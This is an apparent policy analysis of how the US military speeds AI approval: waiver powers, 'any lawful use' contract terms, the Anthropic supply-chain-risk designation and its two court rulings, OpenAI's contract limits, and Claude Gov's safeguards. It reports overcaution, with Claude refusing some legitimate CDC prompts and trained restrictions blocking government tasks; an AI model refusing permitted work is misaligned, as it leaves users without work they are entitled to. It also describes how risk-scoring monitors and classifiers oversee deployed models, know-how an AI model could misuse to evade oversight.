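A program can often speed up its ATO without a waiver. One office can accept another's security tests, a practice called reciprocity, or software can run checks that staff used to do by hand. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up security approval for vendors' software, and it plans to add frontier AI models to the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). If the tools find as many flaws as staff did, faster approval won't weaken security.

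A September 2026 memo on defenses against drones takes a similar approach, calling for a single approval process that would cut ATO times from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It also requires a joint task force to keep a shared library of hazard assessments and approved fixes. A second base that wanted the gun could reuse the helicopter analysis instead of starting again.

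The same policy puts more pressure on officials who say no. A corrected version, dated November 5, requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). This is partly fair, because safety rules already make officials document the risks they accept, and delay has risks too. But the task force's job is to field these defenses quickly. A safety engineer with a real but hard-to-prove concern may find it easier to approve the gun than to defend a refusal.

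Some recent policies promote speed but keep firm minimum safety requirements. A department instruction on "accelerated mission software", in force since September 8, 2026, encourages programmers to use AI but requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that components must also verify that an AI capability performs well enough before deploying it.

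### The Barrier Removal Board

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy memo created a much broader waiver power. It required the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive non-statutory requirements and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said the department now treated barriers in testing, contracting and network approval as "operational risks".

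Much AI safety policy is "non-statutory", including the department's testing instructions, ethical principles, Responsible AI guidance and Directive 3000.09. Even the legal review of new weapons rests on department policy in the United States, although the law of war itself would still apply. The memo doesn't claim that the Board can override these particular rules, and the directive reserves its own waiver for the deputy secretary, but the memo lists no exceptions. If the Board excused a weapon from senior review, the department could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and that it did not have to notify Congress.

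The memo does not require an emergency, a risk assessment or an expiry date for a waiver, and it does not require the Board to tell Congress or the public. The under secretary, whose Board can waive a test, also receives monthly reports on how quickly the department's priority AI projects are moving, and is therefore partly responsible for the schedule that the test would delay.

Neither a list of the Board's waivers nor any individual waiver appears to be public. Contractors expected the Board to matter, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicted that it would shorten testing and authorization. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the department removed non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal" but then missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects.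 Outsiders can't tell whether the Board has dealt mostly with hiring forms and data-sharing disputes or has waived important safety tests.

The Trump administration has set tighter limits on a different waiver, including a deadline that the Board does not face. The June 2026 White House memo on national security AI tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), officials can waive that rule for at most one year and must report the waiver to the president's science and national security advisers.

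### Exceptions in civilian rules

For civilian agencies, M-25-21 also lets the chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular high-impact system. The officer must find in writing, based on an assessment of the system, that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The benefits agency could use a waiver if, for example, a flood destroyed its offices and fully testing the claims tool would leave thousands of people without payments.

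The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI directive in September 2026 to let its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). This includes its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers have no expiry date, independent review or notice to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 still apply to high-impact systems, but those conditions do not stop the officer from waiving a ban that exists only in the DHS directive.

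The EU AI Act's exception is narrower. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 46 will let a national regulator authorize a system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and the authorization lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system first and apply for authorization afterward, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

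Emergency authorization of medical products in the United States lowers the standard of evidence. After the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies emergency use, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may authorize an unapproved drug, vaccine or device. It must have reason to believe that the product may be effective, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA publishes each authorization with its reasons and can withdraw it quickly. It authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on March 28, 2020, and withdrew the authorization on June 15, after further evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work.

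| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Who must be told | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid acquisition authority | Equipment shortfall that causes or is likely to cause combat casualties | Secretary of defense | Two years, then the normal process | Congress, within 15 days | Not required |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | "Urgent military need" | Deputy secretary of defense | None, but the notice must estimate the duration | Congress, within 30 days | Not required |
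| Accelerated ATO | No emergency needed | Official responsible for the network's security | Set in each authorization | Officials inside the department | Not normally |
| Barrier Removal Board | A "blocker" to AI adoption | Board under the under secretary for research and engineering | None stated | Nobody specified | Not required |
| M-25-21 waiver | The practice would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | Agency's chief AI officer | None fixed | OMB, within 30 days | Summary |
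| EU AI Act derogation | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | National regulator | Limited period during the assessment | European Commission and other member states | Not required |
| FDA emergency authorization | Declared emergency and no adequate alternative | FDA | Until the declaration ends or the FDA withdraws it | The public | Yes, with reasons |

### Two systems that the military fielded early

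There is too little public evidence on AI to judge the harms and benefits of shortened testing, though older systems are better documented. Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude, running inside Maven, helped US forces produce a ranked list of about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, but the department has published no error rate for those targets.

Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing troops in lighter vehicles. The request stalled inside the Marine Corps, and the Defense Department's inspector general later criticized how officials had handled it. In 2007 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates made MRAPs the department's top purchasing priority. The program used proven technology and tested sample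 vehicles against explosions, then ordered thousands while other tests continued. By July 2009 it had fielded almost 14,000.

GAO judged the rapid purchase a success, but the shortened testing left problems for troops to discover. The trucks were tall and heavy, and a military safety report listed 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, almost 40 of them rollovers. The trucks also handled badly on Afghanistan's rough roads, so the department bought a lighter version. Researchers still disagree about how many lives the MRAPs saved. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs protected troops no better than medium-armored vehicles that cost about a third as much.

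The MRAP request waited more than a year before there was anything to test, so waiving every safety trial would not have recovered that time. When the program shortened testing, it kept the trials that addressed the danger most likely to kill people.

The second case is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which launches interceptors from Alaska and California to destroy incoming long-range missiles. In January 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld exempted missile defense from much of the normal acquisition process. That December, President George W. Bush ordered the military to start fielding interceptors in 2004, partly because of North Korea's missile program. The military met the date, but it kept installing new designs before they had worked in flight.

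One was an improved "kill vehicle", the part that steers itself into the enemy warhead. The military began installing it in 2008. It missed its target in both of its 2010 tests and did not succeed until June 2014. GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of proving the design worked and repairing delivered interceptors had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. No one fired a long-range missile at the United States, so no one died, but for several years the country had interceptors in the ground that might well have failed.

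### Does delay cost lives?

Supporters of faster fielding argue that safety reviewers count the deaths a new weapon might cause but overlook those it could have prevented. The January strategy memo makes a broad version of this argument when it tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The argument is strongest when troops are already dying and the new system addresses the cause.

A waiver for urgent need is justified when waiting for tests would lead to more deaths than skipping them. Suppose a drone-defense gun would save one life a month and full testing takes three months, so the delay would lead to three deaths. Suppose also that the gun has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, which testing would find but which would otherwise kill ten people before anyone fixed it. Skipping the tests would then lead to 0.3 × 10 = 3 deaths on average, the same number as the delay. The Army should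 therefore field the gun immediately if the chance of a flaw is below 30% and test it first if the chance is higher.

A short test can be better than either. If two weeks of trials would catch two-thirds of such flaws, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, with 0.5 from the delay and 1 from flaws the trials miss. The MRAP program did something similar by testing blast protection first. But officials have to estimate the chance of a flaw before running the tests that would reveal it, and officials under pressure have reason to guess low.

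The calculation also requires a believable estimate of lives saved. People at a base under attack can provide one, but an office that wants the newest chatbot usually can't. Errors can also accumulate much faster with AI than with a truck. If one in 100 of the targets that Maven generated on the first day in Iran had been seriously wrong, commanders would have received about ten bad recommendations that day.

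Many delays are also unrelated to safety. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon on technology, studied the department's internal barriers and identified 13 in areas such as security, acquisition, information technology and personnel. Removing a useless rule for everyone is usually better than waiving it repeatedly, because each waiver takes officials' time and the programs with the best connections may get the most waivers.

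### When the exception becomes the rule

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 law commentary from George Washington University, argues that the January memo treats oversight and speed as a "zero-sum tradeoff". It says the memo turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception" by labeling network approvals, testing and contracting as obstacles. Programs ordinarily have to justify skipping a test, but with a standing board that exists to remove barriers, testers may have to justify requiring one.

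The commentary also warns that the department is losing experienced purchasing staff through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. Making a good decision about a waiver can take more skill than applying a rule, because someone has to judge which tests matter for a particular system. An office without that expertise may approve any waiver the program requests.

This is a prediction about incentives, and outsiders can't check it without a public record of the Board's decisions. The missile defense case gives it some support. That exemption was also broad and had no end date, and the military was still installing unproven designs six years after Rumsfeld granted it. But one expensive program with unusual political backing is weak evidence about how officials will treat hundreds of smaller AI projects.

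A waiver is bounded when it covers one system and one requirement, someone outside the program approves it, and it ends on a set date unless an official renews it. The end date may matter most, because busy officials rarely go back to cancel an old exception, and a temporary waiver without a deadline tends to become permanent. A good waiver also specifies what replaces the missing evidence, such as a smaller test now and the full test within six months, or a rule that soldiers may use a gun only when no friendly helicopters are nearby.

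Rapid acquisition authority has most of these features, and so do the European and medical exceptions. The Directive 3000.09 waiver requires a senior official's decision and notice to Congress, but it has no deadline. The Board's founding memo requires none of these features, although the under secretary could add them without new legislation. The Board could send Congress a classified list, so secrecy is not a serious obstacle. Even a yearly count would help Congress judge whether waivers were still exceptions. If the Board excused two programs out of 100 from a test, Congress could reasonably call those exceptions, but if it excused 80, the department would no longer really have a testing requirement.

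## Contract limits on how the military may use a model

Defense officials can waive many of their own department's rules, but if they object to a vendor's usage policy, they have to negotiate a change or buy from someone else. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to persuade Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use, failed, and declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reviewed that finding under different statutes and reached opposite results.

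### How a usage policy binds a customer

A hospital that buys access to a language model normally accepts the vendor's standard terms, which include the usage policy. The policy might bar the hospital from letting the model choose treatments without a clinician's review. If the hospital does so anyway, it breaks the contract, and the vendor can usually suspend the account even if no law forbids the practice. Vendors often reserve the right to change the policy. If the hospital buys through an integrator, the integrator has to pass on the limits, because it can't grant rights it doesn't have.

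Federal agencies have a stronger position. They accept a vendor's usual software license only to the extent that it is consistent with federal law and meets their needs. Since 2018, the General Services Administration's standard terms for commercial software have also barred suppliers from cutting off an agency they believe has broken the license.

An "any lawful use" term goes further and replaces the vendor's list of forbidden uses with a single test of whether the use is lawful. For example, if a usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent, an intelligence unit that used the model to track a foreign general would break the policy, although US law may well allow it. With the new term, the contract would permit the tracking if it is lawful. A careful drafter would also state that this term prevails over the usage policy, because both might otherwise apply.

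The term also affects who interprets the limit. A vendor can claim some authority over the meaning of its own policy, but government lawyers normally decide whether a military operation is lawful. The vendor could still object that an illegal use broke the contract, but on a classified network it probably wouldn't learn of the use. The term doesn't retrain the model, so the model may still refuse a request that the contract allows.

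### The January 2026 order

In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8, 2026. No standard clause appears to be public.

The department may have complied without publishing a standard clause. A new clause for all defense contracts would ordinarily go through public notice and comment, but officials can negotiate the language contract by contract. Other transaction agreements, which the department has used with the frontier labs, don't need a standard clause.

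Without a public text, outsiders can't tell how the department defines "lawful". The definition matters most for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so a use that violated it might still count as a "lawful use" under the contract. A clause could settle this by requiring compliance with "law and department policy", but a later secretary could loosen the limit by rewriting the policy.

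### The two limits that Anthropic kept

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

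In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil service. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

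The argument about weapons is largely technical, so testers could check it, and it would weaken as models improved. The argument about surveillance is partly technical, but it also rests on a judgment that the law is out of date, and a government can reasonably ask why a supplier should make that judgment. Anthropic also told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its values, so its objection wasn't only technical.

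The department mainly objected that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it would be a poor arrangement for a commander under missile attack. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits themselves.

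Two incidents added to the department's concern. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, based on media reports in the court record, as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

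In practice, a usage policy was a weak veto. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter a deployed model, so it could only have complained or sued after a violation. But Anthropic decided how to train the next version, which became important in one of the two court cases.

### The February deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors, which would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies supply goods for national defense. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second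 that it was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This ban would have stopped a military tire supplier from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorized such a broad ban.

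Hegseth signed the formal findings on March 3. Their main justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memo's description of Anthropic as a hostile company. The department may have seen the designation partly as leverage, though the statutes aren't meant for that.

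The department also ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. This was separate from the January memo's 180-day deadline for contract language.

### Why there were two cases

The department had acted under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that federal agencies buy more generally. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore sued in California over the section 3252 designation and on March 9 asked the D.C. Circuit to review the section 4713 designation.

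Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier, including as a subcontractor, only if they find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Their definitions of risk differ in a few important words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
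| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The department had no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and the department controlled when to install new versions. It could use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help.

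The judge also found that the department had never seriously considered such a milder measure. The department stated in its papers that none was available but didn't discuss any.

The constitutional findings were more serious. The court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Michael wrote in the memo that the company's risk was rising partly because it dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same usage limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The court also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because nothing showed a real emergency.

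Under the ruling, a vendor that insists on usage limits can still lose the contract. Judge Lin called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The ruling only stopped the government from adding an unlawful penalty.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the department in the other case.

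### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

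The legal question was whether this counted as a risk that someone would "manipulate" Claude so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave both words broad, neutral meanings. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow it. A supplier can therefore meet the definition without a bad motive, since the majority wrote that it depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court and criticizes the result.

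The majority gave less weight to Anthropic's lack of remote access to Claude because the department would need new versions, each trained by Anthropic. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's remark that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas had said at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

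This is a fair point about dependence on a supplier, since a department that builds its work around Claude can refuse an upgrade only by falling behind. The point is weaker as a reason to single out Anthropic, because every lab that trains its own models has the same power. The majority answered that Anthropic had shown it was willing to use that power to impose limits.

The majority also rejected the claim that the department should have tried a less severe measure. It reasoned that the secretary could exclude Anthropic because reviewing each contractor's use of Claude separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. It found any failure to give advance notice harmless, because the department sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused on June 3 to change its decision. On the First Amendment, the majority held that the department had excluded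 Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed about the meaning of the statute. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often interpret a general word by the specific words beside it, and Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covered only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and in Henderson's view Congress did not write the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

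Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself.

The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Extracting data can also be a security risk whatever the motive. But the reading covers a great deal of ordinary software. A program designed to stop working when its subscription expires also "denies" a function. That leaves mainly the other statutory conditions, such as necessity, to limit the power, and judges usually defer to the executive on those.

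*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings can both be correct on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The department had made the same distinction in early September, when it told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

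The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the motives behind the same dispute. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work, and the February ultimatum was about a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's ruling. But the president and secretary attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's public statements as a source of risk, which supports the other court's. The department probably objected to both the refusal and the publicity, but it is less clear whether it would have done more than cancel the contract if Anthropic had refused quietly.

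For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, despite the California ruling. The effect on contractors is less clear. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the California case said the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from writing military software with it under a general license. Those statements did not address the section 4713 designation.

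On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning as a full court. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. In April the same court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want to manage military AI purchases during a war.

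### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also protected limits similar to Anthropic's. The published excerpts show how OpenAI tried to do both.

Under the weapons term, the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 does not always require manual control, and if no other rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the term does not forbid a model from independently directing it. Anthropic's limit would have applied whether or not such a rule existed.

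The original text on surveillance mostly listed existing laws, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Critics pointed out that a promise to obey the law adds little to an "all lawful purposes" term. In early March, OpenAI and the department added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further contract change before using the service.

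The amendment may go beyond existing law, since agencies have bought some kinds of personal data without a warrant. If so, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI fairly close to one it had rejected from Anthropic days earlier. But the amendment begins by tying the promise to "applicable laws", so the department could argue that it forbids only what is already illegal. Because of the words "intentional" and "deliberate", the limit also may not cover information about Americans that the government collects while pursuing someone else.

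OpenAI said that its contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly for weapons, because it cites the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 by date. The department is supposed to be revising that directive. If the new edition is looser, OpenAI and the department may disagree about which edition applies.

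Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in an internal message that became public. The message is weak evidence against them, because he was writing about a direct competitor on the day Anthropic lost its government business. OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards and on keeping its own staff involved, which could matter more than the contract's wording. The public has seen only excerpts of the contract, and an unpublished provision could strengthen or weaken the limits.

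### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with several companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The group grew to eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included. Some of the eight supply chips or cloud computing, so the agreements do not cover eight competing frontier models.

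The department did not publish the contracts. The Information had reported in April that Google's classified agreement allowed use for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly also stated that the model was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that Google had no right to veto lawful government decisions.

| Terms | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
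|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if legal | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if legal |
| OpenAI, as amended | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent control where law or policy requires a human |
| Google, as reported | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Not intended without appropriate human oversight |

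A statement that a product is "not intended" for a use is weaker than a buyer's promise not to use it that way. It still puts the buyer on notice that the supplier doesn't vouch for the product in that role, and it could affect who bears the blame for a failure. But a supplier with only such a statement in its contract would have difficulty getting a court to stop the use.

### The term reaches civilian buying

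The president's order of February 27 covered civilian agencies as well as the military. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. None of these agencies had objected to Anthropic's limits on weapons. Judge Lin later ruled that most of the civilian agencies she considered had acted unlawfully in cutting ties with Anthropic.

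In March GSA proposed a standard AI clause for its contracts. The draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies. Under that wording, a vendor could not have stopped the benefits agency from using a chatbot to decide disability claims, even if the vendor's usage policy forbade automated benefits decisions.

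Vendors objected that a company reselling someone else's model might be unable to grant such broad rights. GSA softened the clause in a second draft, issued in June, and does not appear to have issued a final version. For now, a civilian agency's rights depend on the contract it negotiates and on the White House memos that the contract must follow.

An "any lawful use" term would be less risky for the benefits agency than for a military command. If the agency uses a model to decide claims, M-25-21's minimum practices still apply and would replace much of the protection a vendor's usage policy had provided. National security systems are exempt from those practices.

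The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also affect vendors to civilian agencies. The 2018 law lets the heads of federal agencies exclude vendors, not only the secretary of defense. A civilian agency could try to use the broad reading of "manipulate" against a vendor that insisted on its usage policy. The agency would still have to find a national security risk, which would be hard for disability claims but easier for power grids or tax records.

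### Is "lawful" a sufficient limit?

Supporters of the term argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* describes such limits as "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use an important technology. It accepts that use restrictions are generally legal and common, but urges caution when they concern basic questions of privacy and national security.

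There is also a practical argument for a single legal standard, which is easier to teach and plan around than several vendors' policies. A military system may combine models from several vendors, and if each has its own policy, a commander has to follow all of them. Any vendor can also change its policy or be sold to a new owner. The law already forbids many of the worst uses, such as deliberately attacking civilians, and officers can face prosecution for them.

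These arguments are convincing about who should have the final decision. They are less convincing about whether current law is enough.

Surveillance is the clearest example. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data bought from commercial brokers. Analysts studying such data by hand could follow only a limited number of people, but a language model could help combine location, purchase and social media records for millions. Each step might be lawful, but the result would look much like the mass surveillance that many people assume the law forbids.

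Legal limits are also hard to enforce when programs are secret. People usually cannot challenge surveillance in court unless they can show that it affected them. Government lawyers may approve a program under an interpretation of the law that no judge reviews for years. A vendor's policy would help little if the vendor could not see how customers used its model, but negotiating over the policy can at least make a disagreement public, as it did in Anthropic's case.

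For weapons, the main problem is that a use can be lawful even when a particular model isn't reliable enough for it. Using a wildly inaccurate system near civilians could violate the law of war, but that law sets no maximum error rate. If a model misidentifies one target in 50, lawyers could disagree about whether using it is legal, while the engineers who built it might be certain that it isn't ready.

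A contract could limit how the military uses a model without giving the vendor a veto over missions. Aircraft manufacturers specify the speeds and loads their planes can safely withstand. An air force may exceed those limits in an emergency without calling the manufacturer, but it knows it is taking a risk. An AI contract could similarly state the conditions in which the vendor has evidence that its model works. It could require the department to run its own tests and have a named official accept the risk before using the model outside those conditions. The limits would relax as better evidence became available.

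This would have answered much of Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons but would not have settled the one about surveillance, because a highly accurate surveillance system can be more troubling than an unreliable one. Congress is better placed than either a vendor or the department to set limits on surveillance, for example by requiring a warrant before agencies use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. Until it does, an "any lawful use" term lets the government rely on its own reading of laws that mostly predate the technology.

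## Safeguards inside models supplied to the military

A model may refuse a request that the contract allows or readily do something that the contract forbids. Labs change some safeguards for military customers and leave out others, so a hospital and a military command that both use Claude don't have the same protection.

### Claude and Claude Gov

Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The table compares Claude Gov with the commercial version, mainly using facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in Anthropic's lawsuit.

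| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the model to national security users |
| Real-time detection and intervention | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them or change the model's answers |
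| Usage monitoring | Anthropic can act on what its software detects | Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the risk scores |
| Usage policy | Standard limits, which Anthropic can back up with technical measures | Fewer limits, which exist only in the contract |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | Anthropic can update its filters or suspend a customer | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model |

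When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refuse less often when handling classified information. An ordinary model may take a "top secret" marking as a sign of a leak and decline to summarize the document, which would make the model useless to an intelligence analyst. Anthropic does not appear to have published a full account of how else the training differs.

That training matters more in the government version because it is the only one of Anthropic's safeguards there that can stop misuse. If an analyst asks Claude Gov to trace a former partner's movements and the model doesn't refuse, the software may give the prompt a high risk score, but no one can respond until someone with access reads the score. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general reported 12 cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance systems over the previous decade, several of which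 involved looking up partners or former partners.

The government has good reasons to keep the vendor out of its systems. A list of prompts could reveal military targets, and a filter that wrongly blocked a request during an attack could lead to deaths. But excluding the vendor also delays fixes. If Anthropic found that a model obeyed instructions hidden in documents, it could quickly add a filter for its commercial customers but could only warn the Department of Defense, which would have to add its own protection or wait for a new model and test it.

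### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified work. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protective systems around the model. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates and updates classifiers, programs that sort prompts or answers by risk. The company says it does not supply models with their "guardrails off" or install them on edge devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government.

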